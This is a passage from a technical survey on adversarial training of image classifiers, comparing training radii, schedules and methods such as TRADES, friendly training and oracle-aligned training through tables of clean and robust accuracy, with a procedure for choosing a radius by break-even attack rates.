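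Training draws a radius ε at random, attacks within that radius and also gives ε to the network. Radius zero has probability M/(M + N), where N is the number of non-zero radii and M is a chosen weight. The non-zero radii share the remaining probability equally. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, N is 4 and M is 3, so about 43% of draws are clean and 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 get about 14% each. Lowering M to 1 reduced clean accuracy from 93.85% to 92.08% and PGD accuracy at 8/255 from 45.16% to 43.45%, so the extra clean images at M = 3 did not weaken the defence against PGD.

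The table compares this single network, whose ε is set to match each test, with separate networks trained at ε = 0 and ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy (%) is measured against 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Dataset | Network | Clean, separate | Clean, conditional | Robust, separate | Robust, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.09 | 93.85 | 43.10 | 45.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.42 | 70.71 | 20.10 | 20.34 |
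| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 60.40 | 54.99 | 36.76 | 34.01 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 69.84 | 68.48 | 39.61 | 21.82 |

The CIFAR-10 result is impressive, but on Tiny-ImageNet the conditional network is worse on both measures, and the larger network lost almost half of its robust accuracy.

Even on CIFAR-10, reaching both 93.85% and 45.16% requires two different settings of ε, and whoever runs the network must choose one without knowing whether an image has been attacked. The next table keeps the setting fixed and adds AutoAttack results where Hou and Liu report them.

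| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | Clean | PGD at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, set to 0 | 93.85 | 11.68 | |
| Conditional, set to 8/255 | 87.44 | 45.16 | 25.28 |
| Ordinary, trained at 4/255 | 88.51 | 36.57 | 26.78 |
| Ordinary, trained at 8/255 | 84.07 | 43.10 | 31.29 |

Under PGD, the conditional network set permanently to 8/255 clearly outperforms an ordinary network trained at that radius. This advantage disappears under AutoAttack, and an ordinary network trained at 4/255 is more accurate than the conditional network on both clean and attacked images. AutoAttack is therefore the better test of whether the method is worth using.

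The best setting depends on how common attacks are. Using the PGD figures, 8/255 gives higher overall accuracy than zero when more than about 16% of inputs are attacked at that size. One network could also run at zero for images from a trusted camera and at 8/255 for public uploads, provided that attackers can't reach the camera. Hou and Liu leave unknown threats to future work and suggest detecting attacks or inferring ε. Attackers could then target the detector too, because an altered image that passed as clean would be classified at the zero setting, where the network's accuracy on attacked images is 11.68%.

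## Training at large radii

Addepalli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and at twice that radius. They used a ResNet-18 and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255 and with GAMA, a strong 100-step attack, at 16/255. One of their methods adds weight perturbation to TRADES: before each update it shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss, which favours solutions that survive small changes to the weights. The accuracies (%) were:

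| Training | Radius | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 |

With PGD training, clean accuracy fell by 16.2 points, almost exactly as much as it did for Ding and colleagues' fixed-radius networks over the same range. The drop was 2.0 points per grey level, compared with 1.1 for Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 between 4/255 and 8/255. Accuracy at 16/255, however, rose by 11.0 points.

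TRADES loses much less clean accuracy, only 5.2 points, when the training radius rises from 8/255 to 16/255. But its accuracy under attack also falls, by 14.3 points against attacks at 8/255 and by 9.2 points at 16/255. The network trained at 16/255 is therefore less robust than the one trained at 8/255, even against the larger attacks.

The two losses behave differently partly because the clean term in TRADES keeps clean accuracy high even when the penalty has little effect. The TRADES attack also maximises that penalty instead of the loss on the true label, and Addepalli and colleagues found this attack weaker. When they trained a related method at a fixed 16/255 but attacked the loss on the true label, clean accuracy was again 71.6%, but accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 was 25.9% instead of 15.9%. The two recipes also differ in other settings, so the weaker attack is a likely but unproven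 cause of the TRADES failure.

### An inherent cost or a failed run

A loss of clean accuracy is inherent if no network with the same architecture could be as robust without it. If such a network exists and training did not find it, the run has failed. The TRADES run at 16/255 clearly failed, because the network trained at 8/255 has the same architecture and is more accurate on clean images and under attack at both radii.

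PGD training passes this test because the larger radius did improve accuracy at 16/255. Some of the 16.2-point loss in clean accuracy may still be avoidable, since another training method might reach similar robustness with fewer mistakes on clean images.

### Training that stalls

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that adversarial training could not lower the training loss much on MNIST at L-infinity radii above about 0.35, or on CIFAR-10 at large radii. Changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or PGD settings made little difference. A shortage of data can't explain the failure, because the networks failed on their own training images.

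A good solution did exist on MNIST. When Shaeiri and colleagues took a network trained at radius 0.3 and continued training at 0.4, the loss fell within a few epochs. The final network scored 98% on clean digits and 90% under attack at 0.4. They also measured the loss along the straight line between the initial and final weights. The curve was convex at small radii but not at large ones, which may be why gradient descent from random weights never found the good solution.

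Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, explained how the radius makes the loss surface rougher. Their illustration has one input, x = 1, one weight θ, and the loss ln(1 + e^(θx)), which is low when θ is negative. An attacker who may move x by ε chooses 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative. At θ = 0 the worst input therefore jumps, and the slope of the loss jumps with it:

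| Radius | Slope just below θ = 0 | Slope just above θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

At a radius of 0.6, training can still lower the loss by making θ negative, but the slope on that side is less than half what it was without an attack. At 1.2, the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the classifier ignores its input. This is unavoidable because the attacker can reverse the sign of x. Liu and colleagues proved that linear classifiers with three or more classes always end up ignoring their input once the radius is large enough.

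For a general network with a smooth clean loss, they bounded how much the gradient of the adversarial loss can differ between two sets of weights:

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\;\le\; A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon B$$

The constants A and B describe how fast the clean gradient changes with the weights and the input, respectively. The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the second doesn't. A tiny update can therefore change the gradient abruptly, and the possible jump grows with the radius.

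Their CIFAR-10 experiments with a ResNet-18 fit this account. During the first 2,000 updates, networks trained with a large radius had small gradients and barely moved from their random starting weights. During the last 2,000, their gradients were larger than those of other networks, so their weights kept shifting instead of settling. In narrow networks trained at large radii, the output of a whole layer could stop depending on the image, and the network then made the same prediction for every image.

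### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail while clean accuracy stays high, which makes the failure harder to notice. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses towards zero, often within a single epoch. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained PreActResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with four one-step methods. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under ten-step PGD (%), apparently at the radius used in training.

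| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.63 / 61.53 | 87.25 / 41.91 | 86.89 / 12.08 | 83.89 / 8.86 |
| MultiGrad | 87.56 / 66.49 | 80.62 / 43.33 | 73.50 / 36.65 | 74.87 / 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 87.40 / 66.44 | 79.05 / 48.73 | 69.36 / 37.54 | 61.20 / 29.23 |
| SORA | 87.85 / 66.86 | 79.90 / 48.64 | 72.18 / 37.32 | 67.66 / 27.12 |

High clean accuracy at a large radius can mean that training failed to make the network robust. At 16/255, the network trained with ATAS reached 83.89% clean accuracy, compared with 61.20% for N-FGSM, but it classified only 8.86% of images correctly under attack, compared with 29.23% for N-FGSM.

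The clean accuracies also show signs of collapse. ATAS at 16/255 was more accurate on clean images than N-FGSM or SORA at 8/255. MultiGrad's clean accuracy stopped falling between 12/255 and 16/255, just as its robustness disappeared. Clean accuracy similarly rose with the radius in Zhang and Zhu's one-step runs. At 12/255, the standard deviation of ATAS's robust accuracy was 9.6 points, compared with 0.6 for N-FGSM, so some ATAS runs probably collapsed further than others.

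Teymourian and colleagues traced the collapse to the fixed length of the attack step. If every training attack moves each pixel value by the same amount, the network can learn to answer correctly at that distance and nowhere in between. They call this epsilon overfitting. It shows up when one compares a one-step attack with PGD at several test radii (accuracies in %):

| Training | Test attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 |
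|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | One-step | 38.17 | 91.33 | 58.07 | 49.33 |
| One-step | PGD | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| PGD | One-step | 70.87 | 64.14 | 50.86 | 40.66 |
| PGD | PGD | 70.50 | 63.10 | 45.94 | 30.32 |

The network with one-step training had an accuracy of 38% at a test radius of 3/255 and 91% at 5/255. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so this rise in accuracy means the attack is missing damaging perturbations.

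SORA instead draws a separate step size for each pixel value, between zero and a maximum that shrinks when the loss surface becomes strongly curved. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the maximum almost never shrank, so most of the benefit there probably came from the random variation. At 16/255, SORA had 6.5 points more clean accuracy than N-FGSM and 2.1 points less robust accuracy. Both networks trained properly, so this is an ordinary trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

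Teymourian and colleagues also propose monitoring the cosine similarity between the gradient at the start of the attack and the gradient at the attacked image to detect a coming collapse. One-step training already computes the first gradient, and the weight update yields the second with almost no extra computation. The similarity stays fairly stable while the loss surface is smooth and falls sharply before a collapse. In one run, it began to fall about 50 batches before one-step and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

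Multi-step training can also teach a network to defeat a particular attack without making it robust to stronger ones. Shaeiri and colleagues continued training their MNIST network from a radius of 0.3 to 0.5, where an attacker can turn every digit the same grey, yet the network scored 80% under the attack used in training. The same attack with 1,000 smaller steps cut this to 30%, and a different form of PGD cut it to between 14% and 20%. Their network trained at 0.4 held up under every stronger attack they tried.

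### Raising the radius during training

If large radii make the early loss surface hard to cross, training can start with a small radius and increase it. Liu and colleagues tested a linear and a cosine schedule. The linear one sets the radius at epoch d to

$$\varepsilon(d)=\varepsilon_{\min}+(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\,\frac{d}{D}$$

where D is the length of the warm-up. The schedule clips any value below zero or above the target radius, so a run can spend its final epochs at the target.

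On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, replacing a constant radius with the linear schedule raised the clean accuracy of a VGG network, an older design without shortcut connections, from 71.8% to 76.4%. Its accuracy under a 100-step attack rose from 41.8% to 42.3%. Poor optimisation therefore caused 4.6 points of that network's loss in clean accuracy, even at the usual radius. A ResNet-18 gained only 0.1 points of clean accuracy but 1.6 points under attack. On MNIST at 0.4, the schedules also worked over a wider range of learning rates, and warming up the learning rate instead did not have the same benefit.

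Evidence on training at radii above 8/255 is mixed. Shaeiri and colleagues raised the radius by 0.01 per epoch on MNIST and reached 91% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.4. On CIFAR-10 they tried several linear and exponential schedules, and the networks either overfitted or gained little robustness.

Addepalli and colleagues had more success on CIFAR-10. Their schedule holds the radius at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then raises it steadily to 16/255 at the last epoch. Compared with a fixed radius of 16/255, the schedule increased clean accuracy from 71.64% to 77.16% and accuracy under the GAMA attack at 8/255 from 47.59% to 50.49%, while accuracy at 16/255 fell from 25.91% to 24.93%.

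On CIFAR-100, the schedule raised clean accuracy by 6.8 points and accuracy at 16/255 by 1.3 points. Its average radius over a run is only 8.5/255, but a smaller radius alone would probably not raise both. The recipe also includes weight perturbation, which may have helped it avoid the failures that Shaeiri and colleagues saw.

In a simpler two-stage version, *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) trains the first epochs at half the radius, then gives some images larger radii than others.

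### Starting from a network trained at 8/255

Shaeiri and colleagues' alternative for CIFAR-10 was to train a ResNet-50 at 8/255 for 150 epochs and then continue at the larger radius for just five. Starting from a standard network did not work. They compared the results with a published network trained at 8/255 (accuracies in %, under 200-step PGD):

| Training radius | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
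|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

Increasing the training radius to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and raised accuracy under attack at that radius by 14. Increasing it to 32/255 is hard to justify, since the network then misclassified two thirds of clean images and scored 16% under attack at 32/255, compared with 10% for random guessing. A better optimiser might recover some of the lost accuracy, but perturbations this large can also change the class that people see.

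Addepalli and colleagues repeated the method with a ResNet-18 and compared it with others at 16/255. Square, in the last column, is a random-search attack that doesn't use the network's gradients.

| Training at 16/255 | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| PGD, started from 8/255 | 72.04 | 48.80 | 23.01 | 30.21 |
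| Weight-perturbed TRADES | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 | 24.16 |
| Weight-perturbed TRADES, started from 8/255 | 75.28 | 47.46 | 22.61 | 28.79 |
| Friendly training | 75.27 | 47.34 | 22.93 | 29.47 |
| Oracle-aligned training | 80.24 | 50.88 | 22.73 | 31.16 |

The better starting point improved every accuracy measure for weight-perturbed TRADES, as expected if the original run had failed. For PGD training, it raised clean accuracy by 7.1 points but lowered accuracy at radius 16/255 by 3.7 points.

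That second result looks like the effect of a smaller radius. Linear interpolation between the PGD networks trained at 8/255 and 16/255 gives 21.9% accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 for a clean accuracy of 72.04%. The restarted network scored 23.0%, about a point higher, as did an ordinary PGD network trained at 10/255. Five epochs may be too few to turn an 8/255 network fully into a 16/255 one.

### Friendly training

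In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) keep the radius but stop the attack early. They argue that a full attack pushes many images far across the decision boundary, so training has to fit different labels to frogs and deer that the network represents in nearly the same way. In a small network that separated two CIFAR-10 classes, 20 steps of PGD heavily mixed the classes' internal representations, while an attack that stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image left them mostly separate.

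Friendly training attacks each image as follows:

1. Take PGD steps from the original image, and check the network's answer before each one.
2. If the answer is still right, continue up to the usual maximum number of steps.
3. Once the answer is wrong, take τ more steps and stop.
4. Train on the result with the original label, and raise τ as training proceeds.

Suppose the decision boundary lies three grey levels from an image of a frog along the attack's path, and each step covers two. With τ = 0, the attack stops once the network misclassifies the image, at four grey levels, even if the radius is 16. If the network never misclassifies an image, the attack runs in full. In effect, each image has its own radius, which grows as the network becomes more robust.

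In Addepalli and colleagues' comparison at 8/255, friendly training reached 84.36% clean accuracy and 48.14% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training had 3.2 points less clean accuracy and only 0.4 points more robust accuracy, so friendly training gave up little robustness for its gain in clean accuracy. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) also reports that stopping the attack early improves clean accuracy while keeping accuracy under ten-step PGD about the same.

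At 16/255, clean accuracy is 10.3 points higher than with PGD training, but accuracy under GAMA at that radius is 3.8 points lower. Zhang and colleagues wrote that robustness can be achieved "without compromising the natural generalization". That claim is too strong for large radii, since friendly training still lost 9.1 points of clean accuracy between 8/255 and 16/255. The network trained at 12/255 scored 45.13% under AutoAttack at 8/255, which is unexpectedly lower than the networks trained at 8/255 and 16/255. Each setting was run only once, so the low score could be due to the method or to an unlucky run.

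### Oracle-aligned training

The previous remedies change how training reaches a large radius but keep the original labels. Addepalli and colleagues also wanted the network's prediction to change when a person's label for the image would. They call an attack oracle-sensitive if it changes the label that a person, the "oracle", would give the image, and oracle-invariant if it doesn't.

Asking people during training is impractical, so the method constructs each kind of attack without checking. For a final radius of 16/255 it works like this:

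1. Train at 4/255 for the first quarter of the epochs, then raise the radius steadily. Up to 12/255, use ordinary attacks and pull the prediction on each attacked image towards the prediction on the clean one.
2. Above 12/255, alternate between the two kinds of attack from one batch to the next.
3. For oracle-sensitive attacks, run PGD at a reference radius of at least 16/255, then clip the result to the current radius. Attacks on a robust network tend to resemble another class at this size.
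4. Train the clipped image towards a mixture of two predictions, one for the clean image and one for the unclipped attack:

$$\alpha\,p(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p(x+\hat\delta)$$

5. For oracle-invariant attacks, maximise the loss minus λ times a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which compares two images by a network's internal features. Train the result towards the clean prediction.

The weight α falls from 1 to 0.8 as the radius rises from 12/255 to 16/255. Suppose the network predicts 90% "frog" and 5% "deer" for a clean image of a frog, but 30% "frog" and 60% "deer" after the large attack. With α at 0.8, the target is 80% of the clean prediction plus 20% of the attacked one, or 78% "frog" and 16% "deer". This lets the network assign a somewhat higher probability to "deer" for the altered image than for the clean one.

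Over the same period, λ rises from 0 to 1. A high λ discourages changes that add a visible shape to the image, because such changes alter the internal features a lot. LPIPS usually uses a standard-trained AlexNet, but that network couldn't distinguish the two kinds of attack, so Addepalli and colleagues use a running average of the network being trained.

The method was compared with weight-perturbed TRADES. The ResNet-18 baselines used a radius of 8/255. The last column combines Square and RayS, two attacks that don't use gradients.

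| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Square and RayS at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Baseline | 80.47 | 49.87 | 27.20 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Oracle-aligned | 80.24 | 50.88 | 29.56 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Baseline | 85.36 | 56.17 | 30.87 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Oracle-aligned | 85.32 | 58.04 | 35.31 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Baseline | 59.88 | 25.52 | 11.85 |
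| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Oracle-aligned | 60.27 | 26.00 | 13.48 |

On CIFAR-10, oracle-aligned training at 16/255 gave nearly the same clean accuracy as the baseline at 8/255 and more robustness at both test radii. The standard deviations over three ResNet-18 runs were below 0.2 points, so the gains in robustness are probably real. For comparison, HAT's ResNet-18 had 79.30% clean accuracy at a smaller radius of 12/255.

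The name suggests that the treatment of labels is responsible, but an ablation gives more credit to the schedule. These are the results for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with GAMA as the attack in both robust columns:

| Version | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, neither addition | 71.64 | 47.59 | 25.91 |
| Rising radius, neither addition | 77.16 | 50.49 | 24.93 |
| Rising radius, mixed targets | 78.47 | 50.60 | 24.05 |
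| Rising radius, perceptual distance | 79.29 | 50.60 | 23.65 |
| Rising radius, both | 80.24 | 51.40 | 22.73 |

Increasing the radius during training accounted for 5.5 of the 8.6 points gained in clean accuracy. With this schedule alone, the network's clean accuracy was 12 points higher than with ordinary PGD training at 16/255, and its accuracy under attack at that radius was only 1.8 points lower. Most of the 16-point drop in clean accuracy under PGD training therefore looks avoidable without changing the labels.

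The two additions then gained 3.1 points of clean accuracy and lost 2.2 points of robust accuracy at 16/255, or about 0.7 points for each point gained. PGD training loses robust accuracy at almost the same rate when its radius is reduced from 16/255 to 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues would reply that GAMA at 16/255 changes the true label of some images, so a model shouldn't be penalized for failing on them. Under Square, which they consider oracle-invariant, the additions lost only 0.9 points. But Square is also a weaker attack, and they judged only by eye that its images keep their labels, so the smaller loss doesn't show that changed labels explain the larger loss under GAMA.

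### Whether labels are safe up to 8/255

Addepalli and colleagues assume that no change within 8/255 alters the label of a CIFAR-10 image, and their algorithm keeps the clean prediction as the only target up to 12/255. In a human study, Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of test images attacked at 8/255 that no longer showed their labelled class, which contradicts the assumption as a general rule. They attacked a far stronger network, so attacks on a ResNet-18 may produce fewer such images. Still, the conflict that oracle-aligned training is meant to relieve can begin by 8/255, and the algorithm doesn't change its target until the radius exceeds 12/255.

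A single threshold probably doesn't suit every image in a dataset. Addepalli and colleagues lowered theirs to 4/255 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, because many of its images have low contrast and change visibly under small attacks. In their CIFAR-10 examples, low-contrast images also come to look like another class at radii that leave high-contrast images intact. Their method outperformed the baseline by a larger margin on high-contrast test images.

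Like HAT's helper labels, the mixed targets can be wrong, because they rely on a network's prediction instead of a person's. Keeping α at 0.8 or above limits the effect of wrong predictions, but an image that everyone would now call a deer then keeps a target that is mostly "frog". A natural next experiment would be to start the mixture at a radius that depends on each image's contrast, and to have people label a sample of the attacked training images to check where it should start.

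## Choosing a radius and reporting its cost

The best radius depends on how large the attacks on a particular system will be, how often they will come and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so curves of clean and robust accuracy can't determine it alone. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that assuming an attacker is never present is unrealistically optimistic in most cases, and that assuming one is always present is unrealistically pessimistic. The balance between clean and robust accuracy should instead roughly match the conditions in which the classifier will be used.

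### A procedure

1. State what an attacker can change, in which norm and by how much. Estimate the share of inputs that attackers will alter.
2. Check that people still give images altered by that amount their original labels. If many don't, choose a smaller radius.
3. Train networks at radius zero, at half the expected attack size, at the attack size and slightly above it. Keep everything else fixed and repeat each run.
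4. On validation data, measure clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at the expected size. Drop any network that another one beats on both.
5. For the networks that remain, work out how common attacks must be before each overtakes the next. Choose one by the estimate from step 1, then measure it on test data.

The process sometimes ends at the first step. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) advises most companies against building a robust model, because attacks are unlikely or because cheaper defences exist outside the model. Attackers have less reason to target a model for internal use than one that screens customers for fraud.

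Where attacks are plausible but nobody knows their size, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) offers a rule. It sets the radius at which attacks on a classifier reach a target success rate:

$$\eta(\varepsilon)=1-\frac{\text{accuracy under attack at }\varepsilon}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

For Hou and Liu's standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, η is 39% at 1/255 and 91% at 2/255, so a target of 90% gives a radius of almost exactly 2/255. This is a sensible lower limit, since an undefended network has nearly failed at that radius. But it measures only the network's weakness, not what attackers can do, and they may well make larger changes.

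### A worked example at 2/255

Suppose a defender expects L-infinity attacks of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 images. If attackers alter a share p of the inputs, overall accuracy is

$$(1-p)\times\text{clean accuracy}+p\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) call this the correct classification rate. The table gives this rate for Hou and Liu's ResNet-18s, using accuracy (%) under 20-step PGD at 2/255.

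| Trained at | Clean | Robust | 1% attacked | 10% attacked | 50% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 8.94 | **94.2** | 86.5 | 52.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 76.80 | 92.9 | **91.5** | 84.9 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 79.28 | 91.0 | 89.9 | **85.2** |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 78.61 | 88.4 | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 75.82 | 84.0 | 83.2 | 79.9 |

The networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255 drop out immediately, because the one trained at 2/255 beats them on both clean and attacked images. To compare the other three, let C be the clean accuracy lost by moving to the larger radius and R the robust accuracy gained. The larger radius is better when pR exceeds (1 − p)C, which means

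$$p>\frac{C}{C+R}$$

Moving from standard training to a radius of 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2.00 points and raises accuracy on attacked inputs by 67.86, so it raises overall accuracy if attackers alter more than 2.00/69.86, or about 3%, of the inputs. Moving from 1/255 to 2/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 1.98 points and raises accuracy on attacked inputs by only 2.48, so the threshold rises to about 44%. A defender who expects attacks of 2/255 on a tenth of the inputs is therefore better off training at 1/255.

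The second threshold is less certain than the first. Its standard deviation is about three percentage points if Hou and Liu's runs vary as much as the repeated CIFAR-10 runs described earlier. The choice of test attack matters more. Under AutoAttack, the networks trained at 1/255 and 2/255 score 71.31% and 75.03%, which lowers the second threshold from 44% to about 35%. Switching to AutoAttack barely changes the first threshold.

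The best radius also depends on the network. For Hou and Liu's WideResNet-28-10 under AutoAttack, training at 1/255 is worthwhile above 1% and training at 2/255 above 27%. Training at 4/255, which the ResNet-18 figures ruled out, becomes the best choice above 59%. It is therefore risky to choose the radius on a small network and use it for a large one.

### Unequal costs and varying attacks

These thresholds weight all mistakes equally. If a mistake on an attacked input does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the condition becomes p > C/(C + kR). With k = 10, the 44% threshold falls to about 7% and the 3% threshold to 0.3%. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An ordinary borrower may repay it, or a court may recover the money, but a fraudster may have moved it abroad.

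Their own break-even rule is simpler. They assume that every attack on a standard model succeeds and that no attack on a robust model does. If attackers alter a fraction p of inputs, the robust model's clean accuracy can then be lower by at most p times the standard model's accuracy. For example, if a standard model is 95% accurate and attackers alter 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. The rule works fairly well at small radii. For Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 trained at 2/255, it gives a break-even attack rate of 4.2% relative to standard training, compared with 5.4% from the measured accuracies. At 8/255 it gives 11.6%, while the measured accuracies give 20% under PGD and 26% under AutoAttack.

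Raff and colleagues also consider computation, and say that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much as standard training. That seems too high for ordinary adversarial training, since seven-step PGD needs about eight passes through the network per update instead of one. Training at five radii with three seeds each still takes a lot of computation.

Attackers may also change their behaviour. Samsinger and colleagues model the choice as a game in which an attacker stops when attacks become unprofitable. Suppose each attempt costs 0.3 units and each wrong answer earns one unit. Under attack at 2/255, the standard ResNet-18 is wrong 91% of the time and the one trained at 2/255 is wrong 21% of the time, so attacking the second loses money. If attackers then gave up, the threshold for choosing 2/255 over standard training would fall from 5.4% to 4.6%. Deterrence makes little difference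 here because the robust network already withstands most attacks. Samsinger and colleagues conclude that the most influential factor in practice may be the largest share of inputs that attackers can alter.

A single test radius is not enough when attack sizes vary. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) uses "expected robustness", the average accuracy over a distribution of attack sizes. For sizes spread evenly from 0 to 8/255, interpolating between Hou and Liu's PGD results gives an expected robustness of 61.5% for the ResNet-18 trained at 2/255, 64.5% at 4/255 and 64.9% at 8/255. The network trained at 4/255 nearly matches the one trained at 8/255 and has 4.4 points more clean accuracy, so it is the better choice unless attackers alter more than about nine tenths of the inputs. Under AutoAttack, it also has a higher average than the 8/255 network, 57.2% to 56.5%.

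A needlessly large radius can also reduce accuracy on blurred or noisy images, as in Kireev and colleagues' experiments. Sridhar and colleagues' ResNet-18s were most accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images when trained at 2/255, reaching 82.0%, compared with 75.5% at 8/255.

### Whether to train above the expected attack

Sridhar and colleagues' "overdesign" rule is based on robust accuracy alone. For attacks of 4/255 it gives a training radius of 8/255, which raised their ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 65.46% to 68.50% but lowered its clean accuracy from 88.09% to 84.63%. By the break-even formula, the gain outweighs the loss only if attackers alter more than 53% of the inputs. Training at 5/255 gained 1.96 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.14 points of clean accuracy, which lowers the threshold to about 7%. These results support training slightly above the attack radius rather than at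 twice that radius.

Their clean accuracies also need to be read with care. The standard network's weakness probably comes partly from training for 50 epochs, when the others trained for 200. The shorter training doesn't explain why their network trained at 1/255 scored 88.25% when Hou and Liu's scored 93.09%.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) give better evidence for training at a slightly larger radius than the test radius. They trained WideResNet-28-10s on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and at radii 10% and 20% larger, and tested them all at 8/255 with a strong combination of attacks. For the last two columns, they added 500,000 training images from outside CIFAR-10. Accuracies are in %.

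| Training | Radius | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| PGD | 8.8/255 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 90.16 | 58.72 |
| PGD | 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 89.39 | 58.77 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| TRADES | 8.8/255 | 82.93 | 52.80 | 86.86 | 59.21 |
| TRADES | 9.6/255 | 81.85 | 52.50 | 85.79 | 58.64 |

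Without extra data, increasing the PGD radius by a fifth raised robust accuracy by one point. The drop in clean accuracy is hard to determine because it was about as large as the spread across ten runs at 8/255, which was ±1.20 points. With extra data the spread was only ±0.25 points, and the same increase in radius lowered clean accuracy by 1.54 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.36. That change would improve overall accuracy only if attackers altered more than 80% of the inputs. A larger radius may mostly make up for a shortage of training data.

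Theory gives no fixed rule for choosing the radius either. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves that robustness on test data generally requires a larger radius in training than in testing. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) finds that the best training radius usually differs from the test radius, and that the difference depends on the amount of data and the norm. *CAT* (2020) gives a reason to avoid too large a radius. A network trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.3 made almost no errors on attacked training images but had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than networks trained at smaller radii.

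*Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) compared training radii of 4, 8 and 12/255 against attacks of 8/255, and concluded that a larger training radius improves robustness. These results don't show that the extra robustness is worth the lost clean accuracy in a given system. It is reasonable to include one radius 10% to 25% above the expected attack radius among the candidates and use the break-even calculation to choose between them.

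### The radius or the TRADES weight

In TRADES, changing the penalty weight is a second way to trade clean accuracy for robustness. The comparison by Gowal and colleagues suggests that changing the weight and changing the radius have similar effects near 8/255. Without extra data, PGD training at 9.6/255 came within 0.1 points of the robust accuracy of TRADES at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was no worse. With extra data, TRADES kept a lead of 0.7 points in robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was a point lower. Increasing the radius by 10% within TRADES gave inconsistent results, raising both accuracies without extra data and lowering both with it.

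The weight covers a narrower range. In *ExGrad* (2026), tripling it from 3 to 9 lowered clean accuracy from 84.94% to 82.40% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 50.23% to 53.12%. Clean accuracy above 90% would require a much smaller weight, and TRADES can become unreliable at such weights. Hou and Liu's TRADES network with a weight of 0.2 scored 91.49% on clean images and 27.58% under attacks of 2/255. Their PGD network trained at 2/255 had almost the same clean accuracy, 91.11%, but scored 79.28% under the same attacks.

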